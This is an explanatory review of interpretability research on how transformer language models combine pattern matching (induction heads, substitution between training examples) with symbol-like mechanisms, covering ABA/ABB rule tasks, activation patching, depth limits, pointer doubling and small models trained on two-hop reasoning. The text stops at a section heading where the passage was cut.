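# How pattern matching and symbolic reasoning connect inside language models

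## Pattern matching, symbolic reasoning and what a connection between them would be

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights to improve these predictions, without developers writing in any rules of grammar, logic or arithmetic. The models are good at continuing patterns. If an unusual surname has followed "Mrs" twice on a page, the model is likely to predict it after a third "Mrs". Models also solve problems that seem to call for variables and rules, such as identifying someone's grandmother from two statements about mothers, or applying an invented rule to random words. Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside such networks, can explain much of the pattern continuation component by component, at least in small models. It is much less clear how models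 produce the rule-like behaviour, or whether they use the same components for it.

*Pattern matching* means predicting by finding an earlier or equivalent fragment and reusing what went with it (theorists have a stricter, formal definition). A *symbolic mechanism* is an internal process that works on roles or variables in the same way whatever content fills them, as the rule x + x = 2x holds for any number. A *bridge* between the two would be a causal or developmental link, not just a resemblance, by which the pattern-matching parts of a network contribute to a symbolic mechanism.

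### The dispute over symbols

The question comes from a debate about human minds. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against using networks of simple units, each summing its inputs over weighted connections, as a theory of thinking. Their best-known argument starts from systematicity, which means that the ability to have one thought brings with it the ability to have related ones. For example, we would not expect to meet someone who understands "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs". A system that builds thoughts out of symbols has this property by construction, because the same rule combines the same parts into both thoughts, whereas a network of weighted units is not guaranteed to have it.

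Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that one can build a symbol system out of network units, but held that the explanation would then lie in the symbols, with the network only implementing them. *Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma: a connectionist theory either fails to explain systematicity, or explains it by implementing a language of thought and so is not an alternative to one. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that connectionists had already made many attempts to represent structure in networks, so structured representation could not be the main point of disagreement.

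The psychologist Gary Marcus made the case for symbols again in 2001. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) cites him for the view that human-like abstraction requires innate symbol-processing mechanisms. It also uses a kind of test, the ABA/ABB rule described below, that he and his co-authors used in 1999 to argue that people have such mechanisms.

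Language models have since strengthened the other side. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) argue that modern networks, when held to the same empirical standards as people, show comparable compositionality (the ability to combine known parts in new ways), productivity (the ability to keep producing new structures) and inductive biases (assumptions that steer a learner towards some solutions over others). For example, about 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training data shares. Such behaviour therefore no longer shows that a mind runs on symbols. Griffiths and colleagues still see a role for symbols at what the vision scientist David Marr called the computational level, which describes the problem, while a less tidy process at the algorithmic level solves it.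 They also think it was critical that the networks were trained on language, code and mathematics, which are products of symbolic systems.

They also note that a misspelling or a change of tone can alter what a model does, and that the statistics of its training data can interfere with systematic reasoning, though people have related weaknesses. They leave open three possibilities for what happens inside. Networks might implement symbol systems outright, differ from them so much that theories of cognition should drop symbols, or fall somewhere in between. They think the last is most likely. Researchers can test this directly in language models, unlike in brains, because they can record and overwrite any internal state.

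### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into *tokens* (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each token's position has a *residual stream*, a vector that starts as the token's vector and that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself.

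A *layer* contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward layer (also known as an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). GPT-3 has 96 such layers. Leaving out a normalisation step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of layer ℓ on the stream h as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where h′ is the stream after the attention heads have made their additions. Because every component adds, whatever an early layer writes stays available to much later ones unless some component writes its negative. And because the vector has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, components can keep different pieces of information in different *subspaces*, or sets of directions, without their colliding.

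An *attention head* moves information from one position to another. It computes three things from the stream: a query at the position that receives information, and a key and a value at each position that might supply it. The head compares the query with every key, and the closeness of the match sets how much attention each position gets:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^{\top} K}{\sqrt{d_{\mathrm{head}}}}\right)$$

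Here d is the size of the head's vectors, and the softmax turns the match scores into weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to add up the values and writes the result into the receiving position. Queries and keys determine what the head matches on, and values determine what it copies. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are completely separable, so a head can find a position by one property and copy a different property from it.

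The *feed-forward layer* transforms the contents of the stream at each position separately, and researchers often find it involved in recalling facts. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest score is the most likely to come next. A *circuit* is a set of these components and their connections that together carry out one identifiable computation.

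### The induction circuit

The string *lamp fox river lamp fox* has the form ABCAB, which Barez and colleagues also use. If the sequence is repeating, the next token should be *river*. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to predict it.

The lower one is a *previous-token head*. At every position, it attends to the previous token and copies that token's identity forward. At position 3, it reads *fox* from position 2 and adds a record to the stream, which amounts to "preceded by *fox*". The stream at position 3 now carries both *river* and this record.

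The higher head is the *induction head*. At position 5, it forms its query from the current token, *fox*. Its keys come from the previous-token head's records, and only position 3 has a record of *fox*, so the induction head attends to position 3. Its value comes from the token at position 3 itself, *river*. The head copies *river* into position 5, which raises the logit for *river*.

In the induction circuit, the keys come from one token back. A single attention layer cannot do this, because each of its heads compares only two tokens and has no access to what came before either of them. Elhage and colleagues found that attention-only models with one layer rely on cruder regularities of the form "if A occurred earlier and B is the current token, C becomes more likely", which the weights store as something like a table. The induction circuit does not need such a table, and in their two-layer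 model it worked on a random sequence of tokens repeated three times.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current one, which the *prefix-matching score* measures, and it must raise the probability of the token it attends to. The definition sensibly doesn't specify the mechanism, since they saw signs in GPT-2 of a different one that passes along the position of the earlier copy and moves one place forward from it.

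Olsson and colleagues argued more broadly that induction heads may account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as later tokens being easier to predict than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. In their study of 34 models, in-context learning rose abruptly early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from under 0.15 nats (a unit of prediction error) to about 0.4, and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change. But when the researchers altered the architecture so that each key could mix in the key of the preceding token, one-layer models acquired in-context learning too, and deeper models acquired it sooner.

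Olsson and colleagues also removed heads, a method called *ablation*. The experimenter runs the trained model with one component's output deleted, or replaced with an average or a value from an unrelated input, and measures what the model can no longer do. A sharp loss shows that the behaviour depended on that component, at least in that model and on those inputs. Removing random components of the same size for comparison helps distinguish a specific effect from general damage. When the induction heads were removed from small attention-only models, nearly all in-context learning disappeared. The main weakness of ablation is that other components may compensate for the missing one, so a small loss proves less than a large one. Olsson and colleagues also had no ablations for their full-scale models. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for the small attention-only models, but as correlational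 for the claim that induction heads account for *most* in-context learning in large ones. Larger models might form other kinds of cooperating heads in the same period of training, and those could account for some of the in-context learning.

The paper's most suggestive finding about symbols concerns *fuzzy* matching. Some heads seem to complete [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* only has to be similar to A, and B\* to B. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head attended to the corresponding word of the same sentence in another language. Another worked on lines built from templates, each followed by a number that identified its template. At the end of "January bird", it attended mainly to the earlier line "April fish", which has the same template, and largely ignored "grey bird", which shares a word. On a range of such problems, about 65 per cent of its attention went to the right places.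 Both heads still met the definition of an induction head, with prefix-matching scores of 0.85 and 0.94.

Olsson and colleagues explain this by proposing that a head matches on whatever earlier layers have put into the stream, so it will match on categories if those layers have put categories there. They present this as a hypothesis, since they could not reverse-engineer heads in models of that size. Even if it is right, matching similar words is not the same as using a variable. *January* resembles *April* because of how the two words behave in the training text, and a rule that holds for any content cannot depend on such resemblances.

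### Three tests of a symbolic mechanism

A symbolic mechanism should process its inputs the same way whatever their content. It should *bind* values to variables, that is, record which item currently fills which role. It should also be able to use an intermediate result in a later step.

The ABA/ABB task is short but requires all of these. Yang and colleagues gave Llama3-70B, an openly available model, two complete examples of a rule and the beginning of a third. After *lamp fox lamp, river coat river, moss drum* the answer is *moss*. After *lamp fox fox, river coat coat, moss drum* it is *drum*. They drew the tokens at random from the model's vocabulary, so the model could not rely on associations between particular words. It got 95 per cent right.

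A literal induction head cannot solve this problem because *drum* has not occurred before, so the head finds no earlier copy to match. If separators stand between the words, the head can match on a separator, but it then retrieves words like *fox* and *coat*, with no preference for *moss*. A head that always copied the token two places back would solve every ABA problem but fail every ABB problem. The model has to carry over a relation among tokens from the examples, which it cannot do by copying a token.

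The induction head does treat all content alike in one respect. As Olsson and colleagues point out, it continues a repeated pair regardless of which tokens make up the pair. But it treats *lamp fox lamp* and *moss drum moss* as unrelated because they share no token. It also has no bindings. To solve the problem, a model must keep track of the fact that A is now *moss*, although A was *lamp* and then *river* a moment ago. Yang and colleagues compare the last step, from role to word, to a program following a pointer to the data stored there. Reuse is less clear-cut, because the induction head does depend on a kind of intermediate result, the record that the previous-token head wrote. But that record is the identity of a token, whereas the ABA task requires the model to determine that role A comes next and then use that result to find a word.

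Good answers do not establish that a model works this way, because models that score equally well on a task can evidently differ in how they do it. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers on the same sort of task with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules. The models generalised to new problems, but swapping the internal representation of the role switched the answer to that of the opposite rule in only 5 per cent of cases. For models trained on ten rules with the same vocabulary, the figure was 95 per cent.

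Swaps of this kind belong to a family of methods around *activation patching*, also called causal mediation analysis. The experimenter copies an internal state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. Yang and colleagues chose their pairs of runs with care. In a version with a single example, one run contains *lamp fox lamp, moss drum* and the other *fox lamp lamp, drum moss*. The third word is *lamp* both times, but it repeats the first word in one run and the second word in the other. Both runs should end in *moss*. Now copy the state at the third word from the ABB run into the ABA run. If the state holds only the word *lamp*, nothing should change. If it holds the role, the patched run should apply ABB to *moss drum* and answer *drum*, which neither run would have produced alone. The score is the shift in the gap between the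 two logits,

$$s = \left[f(c^*)_{drum} - f(c^*)_{moss}\right] - \left[f(c)_{drum} - f(c)_{moss}\right]$$

where c is the original run and c\* the patched one. Using this score on single heads, Yang and colleagues picked out several groups that appear to work on roles, among them what they call symbolic induction heads. Patching gives a more specific kind of evidence than ablation: it can show what information a state carries, where a deletion only shows that something there was needed.

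### Four forms a bridge could take

If a model has a symbolic mechanism, pattern-matching parts could contribute to it through *composition*, a chain of matching steps in which each step works on the result of the previous one. Given *Ann's boss is Ben* and *Ben's boss is Cal*, a match on *Ann* yields *Ben*, and a match on *Ben* yields *Cal*. Each step is no more abstract than an induction head, but the chain reuses an intermediate result. If this hypothesis is right and the prompt also gives Dan a boss, overwriting the intermediate result *Ben* with *Dan* should make the model name Dan's boss.

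*Abstraction* would apply the induction operation to roles instead of literal tokens. A head would find an earlier point where the same sequence of roles occurred and take the role that followed. Fuzzy matching points in this direction, and symbolic induction heads are named for the parallel. But Yang and colleagues report that those heads are distinct from the standard induction heads. The two sets are alike in design, which leaves open whether the literal heads contribute anything to the symbolic ones, during training or while the model runs. Without some contribution, the two are only analogous, not connected.

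The connection might instead be that one mechanism grows out of the other during training. When Li and Webb kept the vocabulary small, their models first solved the task from simple token statistics and acquired a role-based solution only long after their accuracy had levelled off. This order doesn't show that the later mechanism grew out of the earlier one, since it may have formed alongside it and then replaced it. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter would have to delay or block the early mechanism and see whether the later one develops less well.

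In *exchange*, separate parts do different jobs and pass their results through the residual stream. Griffiths and colleagues describe a circuit, first traced by other researchers, that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The circuit includes induction heads, components that detect the duplicated name, and others that inhibit that name, which leaves *Mary*. Unlike a pure chain of matches, it needs parts that suppress a candidate. A large model could well use several of these arrangements at once, and different ones for different tasks.

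All of this assumes that models have a symbolic mechanism, and they may not. They may instead have a very large stock of literal and fuzzy matches, together with statistics from training, that look like a rule where they happen to agree. The failures that Griffiths and colleagues collect fit this view well. For example, the circuit for *John* and *Mary* breaks under small changes of syntax. But the view doesn't explain the patching results on arbitrary tokens well, since it is hard to see which stored match would produce *drum* in the example above. Still, ABA and ABB are about as simple as rules get, so one could accept a symbolic mechanism for them and reject one for arithmetic or chains of family relations. A model may also have both kinds of mechanism with no connection between them.

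### Modular or distributed

How two computations are linked is a separate question from where in the network they take place. In a *modular* organisation, different computations use largely separate components, so damage to the components used by one mostly leaves the other intact. In a *distributed* organisation, the computations share components but combine them differently.

Composition is compatible with both shared and separate components. The matching steps that find Ann's boss's boss could run through heads that do little else, or through the same heads that continue repeated phrases in ordinary prose. Abstraction is also compatible with both. The translation head that Olsson and colleagues describe copies random tokens in one context and aligns French with English in another, while the heads that Yang and colleagues describe look more like specialists. Exchange requires parts that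 are at least partly separate, though such parts may not exchange anything. A mechanism that grew out of another may still share the older one's components or may have its own.

Results on one question are therefore limited evidence about the other. If ablating the literal induction heads did not reduce a model's performance on ABA problems, that would favour separate components over a mechanism composed from those heads, but the symbolic heads might still have depended on the literal ones earlier in training. Much also depends on what one counts as a component. Two tasks can use all the same heads and still keep their information in different subspaces of the residual stream. The organisation is then distributed over heads but modular over directions.

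## What theory says pattern matching can and cannot build

Critics often attribute both a language model's failures and its successes to pattern matching, which makes the explanation hard to test. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines the term precisely enough to predict which questions a pattern matcher can answer. The definition concerns matches between training examples, whose effects end up in the model's weights, whereas an induction head matches parts of the prompt. The evidence in the training examples limits the first kind of matching, and the second kind requires enough layers.

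### Substitution and coverage

Chang and colleagues consider inputs of fixed length that have a single token as their answer. In their simplest task, the *two-hop* task, the answer depends on three tokens by way of two hidden steps:

$$t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$$

The first step turns the first two tokens into an intermediate state, and the second combines this state with the third token. The learner is given only inputs and answers. Suppose its training data contains the eight examples below, where a dash marks a missing combination.

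| First two tokens | Third token 1 | Third token 2 | Third token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a c | p | q | r |
| b d | p | q | – |
| a d | q | q | – |
| b c | – | – | s |

Two fragments are *functionally k-equivalent* if they share at least k contexts in the data and lead to the same answer in every context they share. Here *a c* and *b d* both occur before 1 and before 2, and they agree both times, so they are functionally 2-equivalent. *a c* and *a d* also share two contexts, but they disagree before 1, so they are not equivalent for any k. The number k is how many shared contexts the learner needs as evidence, and a low value risks false matches. Without the column for 1, *a c* and *a d* would agree in the only context they shared, and a learner with k = 1 would wrongly treat them as interchangeable.

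The *substitution graph* has a node for every possible input, twelve here. An edge joins two inputs if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. For k = 2, the graph has three edges, which join *a c 1* to *b d 1*, *a c 2* to *b d 2*, and *a c 3* to *b d 3*. (A fragment may consist of any of the positions, but no other pair in this table qualifies.) The *k-coverage* of the data contains every input that a path of edges connects to a training example. The 2-coverage consists of the eight training examples and *b d 3*, for which the learner should answer r. At k = 3, the graph has no edges, so the learner cannot generalize beyond its training data.

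The other interesting gap is *a d 3*. Suppose the first step has only two possible results, one for *a c* and *b d*, the other for *a d* and *b c*. Then the right answer is s, the same as for *b c 3*. Researchers would normally call this question in-domain, because each of its steps occurs in the training data, but it lies outside the coverage, because *a d* and *b c* never share a context. A learner that assumed two intermediate states could still work out the answer by elimination: *a d* and *a c* give different answers when followed by 1, and *b c* and *a c* give different answers when followed by 3, so *a d* and *b c* must both lead to the other state. Substitution alone doesn't provide that assumption about the task's structure.

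### How much evidence a model needs

To test the definition, Chang and colleagues trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch on tasks with 50 tokens. They filled the tables for both steps at random so that the models could not rely on other regularities, such as a step that gives the same result when its inputs are swapped. They held out 30 per cent of each table's entries from training. One test set combined entries from training in new ways, and the other required at least one held-out entry.

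With 5,000 training examples, the 1-coverage already included every new combination of familiar entries, but in practice one shared context was not enough. When a model with 96 million parameters trained on 10,000 examples, its accuracy rose with the highest k at which a question was still covered, and questions with weak support lagged behind even after 50,000 passes over the data. On questions outside the coverage, the model stayed at chance, about one in fifty, however long it trained. No learner can work out a missing entry in a random table, so this result confirms that the task can't be solved without substitution, but it isn't evidence of a weakness in transformers. The dependence of accuracy on k is better evidence that the model learned by substitution.

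Fragments with the same intermediate state came to have similar vectors inside the model, especially where the evidence was stronger. These clusters were clearest at the second token in an early layer. When Chang and colleagues copied in vectors from a run with a different intermediate state, the answer shifted towards that run's answer, so the clusters affected the output. Pattern matching can therefore build something like the value of a variable, in that one internal state stands for every fragment with the same behaviour.

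Such a state need not resemble any word, so the *logit lens*, a method that converts an intermediate state into token scores as if it came from the last layer, can miss it. In a variant where both steps used the same function and the model was also given the first step on its own, the states did align with the vocabulary.

Chang and colleagues also work out how much data it takes to cover all new combinations. For n tokens and a learner limited to k-coverage, the required number of examples N grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

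$$N \approx n^{c}, \qquad c = 2.5 - \frac{0.5}{k}$$

They prove that this many examples suffice and that, for k ≥ 2, some two-hop tasks need this many. A rough count shows where the exponent comes from. Each of the n³ possible inputs appears in training with probability p = N/n³. Two fragments both appear with a given third token with probability p², so they share np² contexts on average. When this number is small, the probability that they share k contexts is about (np²)ᵏ. Roughly n fragments lead to each intermediate state, and a random graph with n nodes becomes connected once each possible edge has probability around 1/n. Setting (np²)ᵏ equal to 1/n and solving for N gives the formula.

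To measure the exponent, the researchers looked for the smallest data set with which a model reached 99 per cent accuracy on new combinations soon after it had learned the training examples. They repeated this with 50 to 200 tokens. The exponent was 2.13 for a model with 68 million parameters, 2.26 for one with 96 million and 2.28 for one with 1.5 billion. At 2.26, doubling the number of tokens multiplies the data needed by nearly five. The exponent for a Mamba model, which has no attention, also fell within the predicted range.

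Larger models thus did not avoid the growing need for data on this task. The agreement with theory is looser than it may seem, because the formula allows exponents from 2 to just under 2.5, depending on k, and nobody knows in advance which k describes a trained network. The exponents were also stable for a three-hop task, at 2.50 to 2.61. But on a task that combines two separate first steps, the exponent fell from 2.47 to 2.17 as the models grew.

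### When a variable acts by two paths

Substitution has more trouble when one token affects the answer in two ways. In what Chang and colleagues call the *non-tree* task, the second step receives x₂ directly, in addition to the intermediate state:

$$t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_2, x_3)$$

In the table above, *a c* and *b d* would still produce the same intermediate state, but the second step could now also depend on whether the second token is c or d, so the two rows might differ anywhere. Only fragments with the same second token would remain safely interchangeable.

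With 50 tokens, this task has about 61,000 combinations of familiar entries. Models trained on 50,000 of them still failed to master the rest under conditions sufficient for the two-hop task, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters did no better. After 36,000 passes over the data, one model reached 96 per cent, but its internal vectors clustered by the combination of intermediate state and x₂, with almost no clustering by the intermediate state alone. A symbolic mechanism would compute the intermediate state once and treat it the same way for every value of x₂. This model had learned something closer to 50 versions of the variable, one for each value of x₂.

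Training models to write out the intermediate states before the answer (*chain of thought*) solves only part of the problem. It lowered the exponent for the three-hop task from 2.58 to 1.76. Tasks with two, three and five hops then had nearly the same exponent, presumably because writing each state splits a long chain into single steps. On the non-tree task, written steps improved accuracy but did not make it perfect, and the internal vectors still depended partly on x₂. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model still gets too little evidence that the second step uses the written state the same way for different values of x₂.

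### Generalising beyond coverage

Chang and colleagues name two other mechanisms that can take a learner outside its coverage. *Property-based* generalisation relies on a fact about a step that holds for all inputs. For example, a learner that treats addition as commutative can get 5 + 7 from 7 + 5 even if no shared context links them. *Shared-operator* generalisation uses the same computation in several places. If both steps of a problem apply the relation "mother of", a learner with a single procedure for this relation can use any "mother of" fact it knows in either step.

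The random tables were designed to exclude both mechanisms, so the results describe a learner that can rely only on substitution. Real tasks usually mix all three, and the paper describes its classification as preliminary. The classification helps explain the *reversal curse*, in which a model trained on statements of the form "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". The statements supply no evidence of functional equivalence for the reverse direction, so a model would need to know something about the relation itself to make the inference.

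Under this classification, induction heads are closer to a shared operator than to substitution between training examples, because they work on any tokens in any position. Researchers nevertheless tend to treat them as the standard example of pattern matching. Once a model has induction heads, the limits of coverage don't apply to them, and the remaining question is how many times the architecture lets the model repeat the operation.

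### Why one hop takes two layers

A single attention layer must be very large to do even one induction step on long inputs. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove this using a game in which Alice has a list of bits and Bob has a position in the list. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must name the bit at his position. Since Alice doesn't know the position, her message must contain at least as many bits as the list.

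Now we put a question mark before the bit that Bob wants, a zero before each of Alice's other bits, and another question mark at the end. If Alice's list is 1 0 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the string is *0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?*. An induction head at the end of the string should find the earlier question mark and output the token after it, which is the bit that Bob wants.

In a single layer, each head computes a weighted average over the string. The weight of a token depends only on that token, its position and the final question mark, not on the token's neighbours. So Alice can compute her bits' contribution without knowing where Bob put his marker, and for each head she sends Bob only their weighted average and total weight. Bob adds the contribution of the markers and computes the answer. If the layer were small, this message would be shorter than the list, which is impossible. The number of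 heads times their width times their numerical precision must therefore grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

With two layers, a fixed number of heads of fixed width is enough, and precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the input length. The previous-token head makes this possible by linking each bit to its marker.

The limit doesn't rule out a wide layer succeeding on a short input. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves a similar limit on composing two functions in one layer, which holds only when the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. Matching a longer fragment doesn't require more layers. According to *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), two layers can represent induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens instead of just one.

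### Chaining matches by pointer doubling

Following a chain of matches is a different matter. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, define *k-hop induction*, where k now counts hops instead of shared contexts. Write Xᵢ for the token at position i. One hop finds the most recent earlier copy of this token and lands on the position just after it, and each further hop starts where the last one landed:

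$$\mathrm{find}^1(i) = \max\{\, j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i \,\}, \qquad \mathrm{find}^k(i) = \mathrm{find}^1(\mathrm{find}^{k-1}(i))$$

The answer is the token at the position that the last hop reaches.

In the string *Dan Eve Cal Dan Ben Cal Ann Ben Ann*, each of the first four pairs is an employee followed by that person's boss. Starting from the final *Ann*, one hop leads to *Ben*, two to *Cal*, three to *Dan* and four to *Eve*. If every hop needed its own layer, long chains would require very deep models. Pointer doubling avoids this because all positions work at the same time. Each position first stores a pointer to the position one hop away. It then copies the pointer stored there, which gives it a pointer two hops long. Repeating this step gives pointers four hops long, then eight.

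| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Dan | Eve | Cal | Dan | Ben | Cal | Ann | Ben | Ann |
| One hop, after layer 2 | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | – | 6 | 8 |
| Two hops, after layer 3 | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | – | 4 | 6 |
| Four hops, after layer 4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | 2 |

In layer 4, position 9 follows its two-hop pointer to position 6, finds that position 6 has a two-hop pointer to position 2, and retrieves *Eve*. For numbers of hops that are not powers of two, each position also keeps a partial result and extends it in the layers where the binary form of k has a 1. Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with

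$$L = \lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$$

layers, one head per layer and a fixed width can perform k hops. Sixteen hops take six layers, and a thousand take eleven.

Only the first two layers of this construction form an induction circuit. The later heads go to a stored address instead of comparing tokens. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) includes this operation among its standard recipes for building transformers by hand. So the efficient form of composition uses literal matching to set up the links and a different kind of head to combine them. At the last position, an experimenter would find *Ben*, *Cal* and *Eve* one after another, without the *Dan* they might expect before *Eve*, because the last jump passes over it.

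The chain works for any names and reuses intermediate results, as a symbolic mechanism should. But each hop searches only to the left of the position the previous hop reached, so listing the same four pairs in the opposite order would break the chain after *Ben*. No number of hops can solve the ABA problem that ends in *moss drum*, because even the first hop has no earlier match to find. Composing literal matches could explain how a model follows a chain of relations, but not how it applies a rule to new words.

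Sanford and colleagues argue that a transformer could not do with even fewer layers, but their argument depends on the *one-versus-two-cycle conjecture* from the theory of parallel computing, which researchers widely rely on but nobody has proved. The conjecture concerns many machines that exchange messages in rounds, each with too little memory to hold the whole input. Under the conjecture, these machines need a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of N to tell a single ring of N points from two rings of half the size. Such machines can imitate a transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds, and k-hop induction on a suitable string amounts to walking far enough around the ring to tell the two cases apart. A transformer much narrower than k that solved the task in far fewer than log k layers would therefore refute the conjecture.

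*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves a limit without relying on a conjecture, though for a different task, sequential function composition. A model with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence over n tokens if the product of its number of heads, width and precision is at most n to the power of 2⁻⁴ᴸ. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even with a million tokens the threshold is barely above 1. The theorem matters for theory, but it doesn't rule out any model of realistic size.

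Written steps can replace layers, but it may take many steps to replace a few layers. Sanford and colleagues show that a one-layer transformer must write at least k intermediate tokens to perform k hops, unless it is very large. It has to take the hops one at a time, whereas a deeper model can double the number of hops with each layer. They leave open how much written steps would help models with more than one layer.

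### From what a transformer can express to what it learns

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, and the formula suggests that a language model with dozens of layers has more than enough depth. They don't show that training finds such weights. Sanford and colleagues examined this by training small models with two to six layers on strings of 100 tokens from an alphabet of four, with 0 to 16 hops. The longest chain that a model handled with small error doubled with each added layer, from one hop with two layers to 16 hops with six, as the formula predicts.

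The attention patterns resembled the construction too. In a six-layer model, a head in the first layer attended to the previous token, one in the second layer attended to the one-hop target, and heads in later layers attended to more distant targets. This is good evidence that training can find pointer doubling, but comparing attention patterns with the predicted positions doesn't establish what the heads contribute to the answer. The conditions were also favourable, because the models were wider than their inputs were long. Shallow models had some success on chains that the construction could not follow at their depth, perhaps by memorising more of the short strings. Doubling the width helped about as much as adding a layer.

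The content of the training data may matter more than depth. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies a similar task and considers learners given only the final answers, which learn from averages over the data, roughly as gradient-based training does. With feasible computation, the number of examples such a learner needs grows exponentially with the number of composed steps. If training starts with one step and moves on to two, four and eight, a transformer of logarithmic depth can learn the task from a number of examples that grows only polynomially. Each stage supplies the pointers that the next layer has to combine.

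Sanford and colleagues' models may have benefited in the same way, because they were trained on short and long chains together. Ordinary text has plenty of one-hop repetitions, but it doesn't then present two-hop and four-hop problems in order. A language model could therefore have enough depth for pointer doubling and still learn a slower chain of matches or memorise answers instead.

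## Small models trained on multi-step problems

Researchers test whether training produces such a chain of matches by training a small transformer from scratch on a single multi-step task and working out what each head does. Because they generate all the data and the model has only a few heads, they can often trace an answer from the prompt to the output. Several of these models clearly compose steps, usually by the slow method of one hop per layer.

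### Two hops within the prompt

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, trained a three-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Each prompt contains five chains, each made of two pairs of names, such as *Ann Ben* and, somewhere later, *Ben Cal*. The prompt ends with the first name of one chain, and the correct answer is the last name in that chain, so a prompt ending in *Ann* should produce *Cal*. The researchers drew the names from a vocabulary of 30 tokens and reshuffled them for every prompt so that the model could not memorise which names go together.

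The trained model answers almost perfectly. In layer 1, the head copies the first name of each pair into the position of the second, as a previous-token head would. In layer 2, the last position matches *Ann* with the record stored at *Ben* and copies *Ben*. In layer 3, it matches *Ben* with the record stored at *Cal* and copies *Cal*. Layers 2 and 3 both perform the induction operation, and layer 3 uses the result of layer 2.

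Pointer doubling also takes three layers for two hops, so the number of layers did not favor either method. With doubling, the head in layer 3 would have attended to a stored address, but here it matches on a name again. This name-matching method needs k + 1 layers for k hops, so 16 hops would take 17 layers, compared with 6 for doubling. The models that Sanford and colleagues trained had too few layers to follow long chains by matching names, which may be why they learned to double.

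The evidence for this circuit comes mostly from attention patterns and the logit lens. Guo and colleagues also skipped all the feed-forward layers, which barely changed accuracy, so the heads must do nearly all the work. For causal evidence, they simulated the chain with just three adjustable numbers, α, β and γ:

$$w_1 = S(\alpha, N), \quad w_2 = S(\beta w_1, 2N), \quad w_3 = S(\gamma w_1 w_2, 2N), \qquad S(u, M) = \frac{e^u}{e^u + M}$$

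Here w₁ is how strongly the second name of a pair attends to the first, w₂ is how strongly the last position attends to *Ben*, and w₃ is how strongly it then attends to *Cal*. N is the length of the prompt, and M is the competition from other positions. Because w₂ depends on w₁, and w₃ on both, strengthening a later match helps little until the earlier ones work. The simulation made no progress for about 1,000 training steps and then learned all three matches together, much as the transformer's accuracy jumped after about 800. So a chain of matches would appear abruptly in training. The simulation is weaker evidence that the transformer contains such a chain, since the researchers built the chain into the simulation. A more direct test would overwrite *Ben* at the last position with another name and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

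*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) eliminates units from two five-layer transformers trained on two-hop induction to find a small set that still solves the task. In both models, this set included a previous-token head, two matching heads in a chain, and a unit that reads out the answer. It also included helper units that raised accuracy but did not belong to any standard induction circuit, three in one model and one in the other. These helper units can therefore differ between models trained on the same task.

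Before its accuracy jumped, the model of Guo and colleagues used a shortcut that in effect added up the second names of all pairs and subtracted the first names. *Ben* is the second name of one pair and the first name of another, so it cancels out, while *Cal* and the last names of the other four chains remain. The model then guessed among these five names. Llama2-7B, an openly available language model with 7 billion parameters, seems to guess similarly, since adding one distracting chain to the prompt halved the probability it gave to the right answer. After further training on 1,000 prompts with one distracting chain each, it mostly answered correctly even with five chains in the prompt. This is consistent with it having switched to following the chain, but its answers alone don't show which heads are responsible.

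### Climbing a tree backwards

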